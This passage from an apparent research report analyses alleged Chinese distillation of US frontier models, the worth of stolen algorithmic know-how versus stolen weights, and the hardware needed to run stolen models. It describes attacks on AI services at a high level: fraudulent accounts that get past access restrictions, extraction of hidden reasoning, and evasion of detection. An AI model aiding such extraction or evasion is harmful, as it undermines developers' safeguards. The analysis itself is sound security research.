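The count may partly reflect which American companies looked for copying. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation. If they also provided the most evidence, Claude and GPT would appear more often than Gemini and Grok even if the Chinese companies had used all four equally.

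The agencies' reported account also doesn't fully fit the models' release dates. The agencies reportedly say that DeepSeek used the answers to train its models R1 and V3, and they list GPT-5 among the sources. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 can only have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### What the developers reported

Much of the public detail comes from the developers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Google disclosed attempts to copy Gemini the same month.

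Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gives the most detailed account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it accused three Chinese companies of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has one of the longest lists of models in the advisory but accounted for only about 1% of the Claude traffic in Anthropic's disclosure, so a long list doesn't show that a company relied heavily on each model.

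In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, reports at least 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these numbers.

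The advisory's best-known example of quick switching is MiniMax, which reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic's account supports the timing, but according to that account MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic, not all of it, and the move was from one Claude model to another. The episode therefore shows how closely a copier can follow one developer's releases rather than how quickly it can switch between developers. The agencies may have got the story from Anthropic, so the advisory isn't necessarily an independent source.

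### Substitutes, special strengths or a mixture

According to Anthropic, all three companies in its February disclosure targeted Claude's unusual strengths in agentic reasoning, tool use and programming. This fits Claude's lasting advantage at software engineering and suggests that copiers know what each developer is good at.

But some of their alleged choices don't fit this explanation. Moonshot also used Claude for computer vision, although visual tasks were among Claude's relative weaknesses in late 2025. Alibaba wanted help with customer service, which any leading model could probably have provided. And Anthropic sees only what the companies ask Claude, so its records would not show whether MiniMax was sending the same programming questions to Gemini.

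Copiers don't always need the strongest model either. The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, in a campaign that began when GPT-4o was a year old. AsiaOne reports that, as late as February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to teach a smaller model how to organise a team of AI agents. Many models are good enough for this kind of training, so a copier can choose by price or convenience.

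A company may copy several developers' models because they complement each other, or only because a second source is cheap. Suppose training on Claude's answers would raise a student model's score by 10 points and training on GPT's would raise it by 9, but adding GPT's answers to Claude's would bring only 1 more point. The two are close substitutes, yet a company that can buy GPT's answers for very little will still use both.

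A second source does seem to be cheap. The advisory describes "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to American models at a fraction of the official price. It also describes central systems that route requests to different models and providers, partly based on cost. A company with such a system can add another developer's model with little extra work.

These systems also provide the clearest public evidence of displacement. When a developer blocks one way of reaching a model, the requests automatically go through another, according to CyberInsider. The copier may still be using the same model, however. For example, stronger checks on Anthropic's own website could lead a copier to use Claude through a cloud company instead of switching to OpenAI.

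Events after February also give little sign that Chinese companies switched from one developer's models to another's. Anthropic named Moonshot, announced better detection and tightened its checks on new accounts. The agencies nevertheless accuse Moonshot of later taking data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Alibaba's campaign against Claude began in April, so Anthropic's measures evidently did not make Claude unattractive. This is weak evidence, though, because other developers may have tightened their checks at the same time, and nobody has published the companies' traffic to OpenAI or Google for comparison.

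### Why a weight thief might choose differently

A Chinese company risks little by using several developers' models. If Anthropic closes an account, a new one replaces it, and one reseller network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A state can lose much more from a failed break-in, so the distillation campaigns aren't evidence that a state would also attack several developers.

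Distillation also makes it easier to combine a second source with the first than weight theft does. A company can train a single model on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. A thief with the weights of Claude and GPT can't simply merge the two files, because models with different architectures have no matching parts. The thief could run both models, or use both to train a third, but either would take extra chips and work.

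It was also companies, rather than spies, that chose these models. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the government directed them. CyberScoop summarises the allegation as tacit encouragement. According to AsiaOne, Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to distil American models. A company that sells programming tools wants programming answers, whereas a military hacking unit might rank the same American models quite differently.

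How often each developer comes up is therefore more useful evidence about theft than how many developers each company used. Anyone seeking AI capabilities has a reason to prefer strong models, whatever their method, so the frequent mentions of Claude and GPT and the rare mentions of Grok are informative about what a thief would want. But this evidence covers only models on sale to customers. The press accounts of the advisory don't mention the restricted Mythos Preview, which a thief inside Anthropic's network might have wanted most.

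### How far distillation can replace theft

Distillation gives a state part of what it would get from stolen weights. The student model runs on domestic computers, where the American developer cannot monitor it, and Anthropic warns that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Chinese state bodies already use models from the accused companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek's model. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes published work on distilling American models' reasoning and avoiding detection, much of it by researchers with ties to the military and defence industry.

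Distillation also reduces what a theft would add, because it improves the fallback model. SCSP gives scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose that distillation contributed 3 of Kimi's points, and that a rival developer's model scores 161:

| | Fallback | Gain from stealing Fable 5 | Gain from stealing the rival's model | Substitution ratio |
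|---|---|---|---|---|
| With distillation | 158 | 5 points | 3 points | 0.60 |
| Without distillation | 155 | 8 points | 6 points | 0.75 |

Distillation improves the state's fallback, which shrinks both gains and lowers the ratio. A state that still wants to steal weights after its companies have distilled all they can therefore has more reason to insist on the best model.

A model trained by distillation usually falls short of the model it learns from. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for powerful computers. It is also limited to the output that customers can see. Developers hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, so DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Such text can be useful for training, but it may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

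Safeguards can keep whole skills out of copies trained on a model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model does well on general benchmarks but badly at exploiting software flaws. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. If so, Claude's refusals of hacking requests also kept hacking skill out of the copy. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since open-weight models tend to lag further at hacking than in general capability. A thief who trained the refusals out of stolen weights would not lose hacking skill in this way.

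Developers can also give suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning, as the agencies advise. They can't degrade a stolen copy of the model this way. Some copiers already check for degraded answers, according to CyberInsider.

Distillation's largest limit is timing, because a developer can't distill a model that hasn't been released. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation leaves a developer dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. CNAS expects distillation to make China "an even faster follower", which helps a state catch up but is nearly useless if it needs the leading model.

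Chinese hackers also continue to target technology companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked them to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on the industry, and said that they were especially seeking AI assets. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure covers the whole technology industry, so it is poor evidence about attempts to steal model weights in particular. But it gives no sign that distillation has replaced hacking.

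### The Chinese defence and the doubts

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI at a July 2026 meeting with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Later that month, the Chinese commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

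Distillation also has defenders in the United States. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying, Caixin Global reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who accused Moonshot of copying Fable, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The dispute is mainly about fake accounts, broken terms of service and scale, and the law is unclear even on these. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

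Others doubt that Moonshot had time to copy Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. But Fable had already been available in June, before the US government made Anthropic withdraw it on the 12th, and it returned on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting answers at least 33 days before the launch. That is still much too short to build such a model from scratch, but it could be enough for the last stages of training, which is where the agencies say Moonshot used the data.

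Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing somewhat supports the second view. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The alleged campaigns began in late 2024 or later, so most of the narrowing probably came before them, and the gap widened while they were under way. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't distinguish the effects of distillation from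 those of China's own advances.

If American developers managed to stop distillation, the effect on China's incentive to steal weights would depend on how much of its progress comes from distillation. If distillation is the main reason for that progress, China's best domestic models would soon fall well behind, and stolen weights would become much more valuable. If it is only one reason among several, those models would stay fairly close to the frontier, and the incentive to steal would increase much less.

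## What is one developer's technical know-how worth apart from its weights?

A state that copies a model's answers, or even its weights, gets the product of a developer's methods but not the methods. The methods are worth stealing too, because a state that knew how Anthropic trains its models could build better ones of its own. But two companies can build equally good models in different ways, so a rival whose weights would be an excellent substitute for Anthropic's may not have the same secret methods.

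### Three kinds of insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on protecting weights to algorithmic insights, a category that excludes weights, raw data and computers. The paper was written with the help of 20 experts on AI and security. It sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which developers use them.

Pretraining insights concern the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. They include the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, and better ways of cleaning data. Post-training insights improve a model after pretraining. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or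 more capable in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts the next few words and a large one checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

A state with few chips can do little with a pretraining secret, because using one requires a large training run. But it could apply many post-training and inference methods to a model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these methods because even a small team could use them to make a public model more capable.

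Two properties largely determine what an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. A trick for getting more out of one company's custom chips may be useless on a state's own machines, while a better way to filter text works almost anywhere. Shelf life is how long the insight remains an advantage, which depends on how soon others discover it or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think shelf life can range from weeks to years.

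OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, suggests how long a major technical secret stays valuable. Reasoning models learn through trial and reward to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, notes that the project behind o1 existed by November 2023 and that the public first saw the model in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described its methods in a paper. A spy who got OpenAI's method in November 2023 would have been about 14 months ahead of that paper, but stealing the same basic method in February 2025 would have been wasted effort.

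### Ready to use, or useful for longer

Stolen know-how can improve every model a state trains afterwards, but unlike stolen weights, it doesn't give the state a model it can run immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model.

They illustrate this with human-feedback training. Someone who stole the core techniques before their publication in 2017 would have had no model to use, but could have made every later language model much more helpful and better at following instructions. The example also shows that a stolen technique's value depends on timing. Language models in 2017 were too weak for the method to matter much, so the secret would have been worth little while it lasted. The method's best-known early success, OpenAI's InstructGPT, came in 2022, when the technique had been public for years.

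| | Stolen weights | Stolen know-how |
|---|---|---|
| When it becomes useful | Immediately | Usually after a new training run |
| What else the state needs | Chips to run the model | Chips for training, data and skilled staff |
| What ends the advantage | Free models catch up | Others discover the method or find a better one |
| Effect on the state's next model | Indirect, mainly through distillation | Direct, if the method still works at that scale |
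| Size | Terabytes | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |

The value of a stolen secret varies more between thieves than the value of a stolen model does, because using the secret takes chips and staff. A state that lacks either could still sell the secret or pass it to a domestic company that has both.

Know-how is also harder to guard, because it exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get at them, and their experts considered recruiting or tricking people highly feasible for all five of RAND's classes of attacker, including amateurs. Participants in the RAND workshop said even an idea as valuable as the transformer could leak in casual conversation at a party.

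RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups of staff so that few people know all of them. At the strictest of its five levels for protecting insights, researchers would work in isolated buildings, could not belong to two top compartments and might have to live on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures justify the loss of research. Companies may reasonably decide to protect their weights much more strictly than their methods. A state that can't copy a company's weights might then still learn how the company made them.

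### What the weights reveal

The structure of a model's weights reveals much about its architecture, such as the number of layers, but much less about how the developer trained it.

A model's weights don't fully reveal how it was trained. Outsiders have had the weights of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen for years, but *Puro-2B* (2026) points out that they still can't reconstruct the original training runs. The companies have not released the exact training text, the order in which the model saw it or the complete state of the training process. The weights also contain no record of failed experiments, and knowing what not to try can save a rival a lot of computing.

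Researchers have begun to recover some information about training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and estimated how much of the new data came from each subject area. At best, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a thief using this method would need the earlier version of the model as well as the finished one.

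*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes another approach, which uses a model's weights to pick a substitute for its fine-tuning data from a large collection of text. Models trained on the substitute sometimes performed almost as well as the original. That could be good enough for a thief, who doesn't need the developer's exact data. But the method covers only fine-tuning, not the much larger first stage of training, and nobody knows how much more information researchers could extract.

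A state that steals a model can also use it to train its own next model, without the limits customers face when they distil a model through its public service. For example, the state could read the written reasoning that the developer hides from customers. This could bring the state's next model close to the stolen one even if it never learned how the developer made the original. To go further than the developer, the state would need its own methods or stolen ones.

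### How much is a six-month lead worth?

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computing power, or compute, a developer needs to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, methods have improved threefold. The value of a lead then follows from:

**Compute multiplier = yearly improvement ^ (months of lead ÷ 12)**

At a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency, six months of know-how is equivalent to having 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times the compute. A state that stole it could use 100,000 chips to train a model as good as one it would previously have needed about 170,000 to train.

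More than one kind of evidence supports the threefold figure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three, based on what companies charge to run their models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The estimate from prices is very uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8.

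Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Its estimate is higher because the older figures mostly miss improvements in post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models that matched earlier capabilities with the least compute.

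| Source of estimate | Yearly improvement | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 times | 1.4 times the compute |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 7.7 times |

The higher figures probably overstate what someone who stole only methods would gain. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better data, some of it written by other models. A thief who learned how a company filters its data would still have to obtain or produce the data. MIRI's figure is for developers catching up with an existing capability, who can often distil a stronger model.

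Frontier developers have also been using about five times as much training compute each year. With methods becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows fifteenfold a year. Six months of better methods multiplies effective compute by about 1.7, a gain the frontier makes in about 2.4 months. So if a state stole six months' worth of methods but kept the same chips, its next model would be about 2.4 months further along than without the theft. With Epoch's estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, the gain is about 3.5 months. Stealing the weights of a model six months ahead would give the state all six months at once.

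So if the stolen methods represent an average amount of progress, a single theft of weights is worth more in the short run than a single theft of methods. Over several generations of models, the methods could be worth more. Their benefit ends after six months if the state's researchers would have worked them out by then anyway, but it can last for years if the researchers build on them and then keep pace with the frontier. An exceptional secret, such as how to train the first reasoning model, would be worth far more than an average six months of progress.

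A stolen method can be worth more to a thief with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from better dividing compute between model size and the amount of data. Both gains grow with scale. Epoch reports from the same experiments that the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs 30 times as large. The experiments were tiny compared with frontier training, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. But if new methods behave similarly, a state with large data centres has more reason to steal them than a state without.

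### A regression on 809 models

These figures describe progress over time, so they can't show whether OpenAI knows anything that Google doesn't, because all developers might be improving together. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of a company's own methods from everything else. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

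Their method is a regression, which splits each score into parts:

**Log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder**

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the logarithm of compute is to base 10. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", captures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to a single model.

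Differences between developers explained 14 to 18% of the variation in performance across all the models. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The best model at the start of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The advantage of OpenAI's methods over Meta's was equivalent to only about 2.2 times as much compute.

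Know-how mattered much more for smaller models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score, with Microsoft and Nvidia the most efficient. But Mertens and colleagues count good data and the use of teacher models as part of a company's know-how. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by larger models, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into those larger models. A thief who copied Microsoft's methods would also need a strong teacher model.

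The 61-fold gap is also a poor guide to differences between the companies a state is likely to attack. In the regression, OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as a small developer and Anthropic about 9 times, which makes OpenAI 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of about two months. When the regression includes only large models from major developers, the factor is 1.75, or six months. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because both companies keep their training compute secret and the researchers had to rely on an outsider's estimates. In the full sample, neither company's advantage over small developers is statistically significant.

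The main results held up under several checks. Leaving out the models with estimated compute hardly changed them. On a mathematics test, compute still explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier, though secret sauce mattered somewhat more than in the main results.

A bigger problem is that the data end in March 2025, before companies began to train capable agents on a large scale. Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models because they could not count the compute those models use while answering. The data therefore would not show a company's edge in training agents. The regression also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so it can't detect a company that suddenly gets better.

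The regression's compute term may also include some know-how. To train a better model on 5,000 times as many chips, a company's engineers must divide the work among the chips and keep the training stable, and RAND counts techniques for both as algorithmic insights. The regression attributes the whole gain to compute. A state with plenty of chips but no experience of very large runs might therefore value a leading developer's methods more than the 80 to 90% figure suggests.

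Meta's experience shows that plentiful compute is not enough. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta rebuilt its pretraining methods in nine months and could then match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold improvement takes about 25 months. The figure is Meta's own extrapolation from small models, but even half of that 25-month gain would mean that one of the world's richest technology companies had fallen well behind in know-how. Meta also caught up quickly, apparently without stealing another developer's files.

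### The case for secrets as the greater prize

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not do much for China, but that stealing the methods being developed for its successors could help it as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He expected weights to become critical later, once a model could do AI research by itself.

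The estimate of 10 to 100 relied on American companies being years ahead. At Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of progress, slightly more than threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold one takes four. Companies had stopped publishing their best ideas, so Aschenbrenner expected wide gaps to open among a few American developers, and between them and both China and open models.

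By late 2026 this had not happened, at least in public. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level, and the best open-weight models were only months behind. If the lead in methods is six months rather than two to four years, the secrets are worth a factor of about two or three rather than 10 to 100.

That does not quite refute Aschenbrenner, who made an exception for secrets that leak immediately and warned that important ones would reach China within two years. If China had been stealing them all along, its models would also have stayed close. Shlegeris points out that distillation could have the same effect, because it lets a developer with inferior methods produce a model that looks nearly as good. The small gap between models is good evidence that something spreads quickly, but not that the developers' methods are nearly equal.

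### How methods spread without theft

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three legal or semi-legal ways for know-how to spread: researchers gossip, change jobs, and work out a rival's methods from public information. Learning that something is possible also helps other companies, because they then know that their effort is likely to succeed. A small academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited information. Several companies followed o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute.

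Copying seems to be getting faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models on tests typical of each period. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, whose release the researchers treat as the start of capable agents, and six months to match GPT-5.2. These times reflect distillation as well as rediscovery. Cloutier and colleagues also prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work to an open model that beats it on their tests.

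Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple is suing, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say such suits are becoming common against rivals and former staff.

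Most of this movement of researchers is between American companies. It makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google better substitutes for one another as sources of know-how, but transfers less of it to China. Epoch notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Secrets tend to spread faster when outsiders can see them at work, which RAND calls observability. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, but using a model doesn't reveal a better way of mixing training data. Even developers of open-weight models keep their data mixes secret, though Shlegeris doubts that these matter much. Secrets that are hard to observe may last longest, and stealing them would save a state more time than stealing an idea it could infer from a rival's product.

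Shlegeris estimates that joining a leading AI company would currently be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate is for an AI safety researcher with friends at the companies, so it doesn't measure what an engineer in Beijing would gain. But it fits the view that the leading companies have few big, lasting secrets left.

Learning a method does not make a state equal to the company that invented it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If methods improve threefold a year, stealing six months of know-how would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to about 5.8-fold. Epoch AI points out that even if a company learned a rival's methods on the day the rival's model came out, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the rival would get further ahead.

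DeepSeek is the usual counterexample, because its models competed with leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute. The company reported that the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million, but that excludes the research leading up to it. RAND cites an outside estimate of about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers. Good methods saved compute in the final run, but finding them took a lot of hardware. A thief might avoid part of that research cost but would still have to test which methods work on its own systems.

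### When a rival's secrets are as good as the target's

The substitution ratio also applies to know-how. Suppose a state's researchers are six months behind Anthropic's methods and OpenAI's researchers are two months behind them. Stealing OpenAI's secrets would then move the state forward four months, instead of the six it would gain from Anthropic's. If every month is worth the same, the ratio is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

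This assumes that every developer makes the same discoveries in the same order, which is sometimes true. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI and Anthropic both knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how best to divide compute between a model's size and its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. A state that had stolen these laws from OpenAI would have gained nothing by stealing them again from Anthropic.

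A spy can't get a developer's secret from a rival that hasn't discovered it yet. In early 2024, a spy looking for the method behind OpenAI's o1 might have found nothing as good at another company. The spy might not have known this, and OpenAI may not have either. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors also had the method.

Companies can also be ahead in different areas. Claude's lasting advantage at software engineering and OpenAI's record score in mathematics suggest that each company knows something about training that the other doesn't, although different priorities could explain both. A thief can't merge the weights of two different models, but it can use two companies' methods in one training run. Suppose that either company's secrets, used alone, would halve the compute that a state needs:

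| How far the two companies' secrets overlap | Saving with one company's secrets | Saving with both |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 2 times | 2 times |
| By half | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| Not at all | 2 times | 4 times |

In all three cases, a state that can rob only one company would gain equally from either, so better security at one could lead it to rob the other instead. A state that can rob both has no reason to do so if the secrets overlap completely. If they don't overlap at all, it gains as much from the second theft as from the first, and a successful theft from Anthropic would not make OpenAI any safer.

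Secrets stolen from one company may work together better than secrets stolen from two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a developer whose training recipe varies in efficiency with the mix of data, and where one team handles the recipe and another the data. A spy who had stolen the recipe would want the matching data methods, and a rival's might not suit it. If the developer kept each team's work secret from the other, the spy would need another operation to get those methods. Even a state that didn't care whose model it copied would then have a reason to target the same company again.

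## Can the attacker run and trust the model it has stolen?

An attacker can use stolen weights without a new training run, but needs suitable computers and software to run them. These requirements differ between models, so two models with the same score can be worth different amounts to the attacker, who may also trust one less than the other.

### How much hardware one copy needs

AI chips, or accelerators, work from their own fast memory, so a thief needs enough of them to hold the whole model. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (another word for its weights) and each takes up one byte:

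**Memory needed = 1 trillion × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes**

**Memory of one server = 8 accelerators × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes**

The model fits on one server, with 128 gigabytes to spare. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve the space they need, but would usually reduce the model's quality somewhat.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, but leading models can be larger than this. The openly downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and need two such servers. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes and would fill five.

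Almost any intelligence service could still afford the eight chips to run one copy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, one of the newest AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Eight chips would cost $160,000 to $320,000.

### Why many users need far more

A single server can't serve many people at once, because it stores temporary data for each conversation in the same memory as the weights. If a long conversation needed 4 gigabytes, the 128 spare gigabytes would hold only 32 such conversations.

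Speed is another limit, because the server has to read every weight the model uses for each token. By Epoch AI's figures, eight Ascend 950DT chips can together read 32 terabytes a second, so a model that used all of its trillion parameters could write at most 32 tokens a second in one conversation. The server can use each reading for several conversations at once, but every conversation adds arithmetic and notes.

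Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or 3.7%, according to 问舟 (2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). This greatly reduces the reading and arithmetic needed for each token, but the model still needs as much memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

DeepSeek's plans give an idea of how many chips a large public service needs. TechNode (2026) reported in September that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia just to answer users, enough for 20,000 eight-chip servers.

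A hacking unit could manage with far fewer chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than its best. One Ascend chip running Flash can process about 26,000 new input tokens a second. At that speed, it would take 64 minutes to process 100 million tokens, the limit that the UK's AI Security Institute set for each simulated attack. But most requests repeat earlier text, so DeepSeek can reuse earlier computation for 97% of the input, and the same rate of reuse would cut the time to under two minutes. Generating output is slower than processing input, and a stolen frontier model would probably be slower than Flash, but a few hundred chips should still be enough for many attacks at once.

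### How much computing power China has

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei could have installed about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in one of China's largest AI data centres. They based this on how much power the buildings could use, which they worked out from satellite images of the cooling equipment.

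Together these are about as fast as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 104,000 H100s in late December and 141,000 in early 2028.

These numbers are small next to Colossus but far larger than a spy agency needs. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the one-terabyte model and leave half their memory free. At 16 chips per copy, Horinger's 910Cs could run about 6,500 copies, and 1% of them could run 65. Huawei also sells a system, described by SemiAnalysis, that links 384 of these chips. Its combined memory of 49 terabytes could hold even a model several times larger than Kimi.

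China's chip shortage matters much more if the state wants to speed up AI research or supply a whole industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced computing is scarce while weaker chips sit idle, partly because of incompatible software.

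Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But putting stolen weights on a foreign company's servers would risk exposing the theft, so rented chips would help mainly by running other work and freeing chips at home for the stolen model.

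### Moving a model to different chips

The software that makes a model run fast is much more hardware-specific than the weights are. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia GPUs. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, while Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

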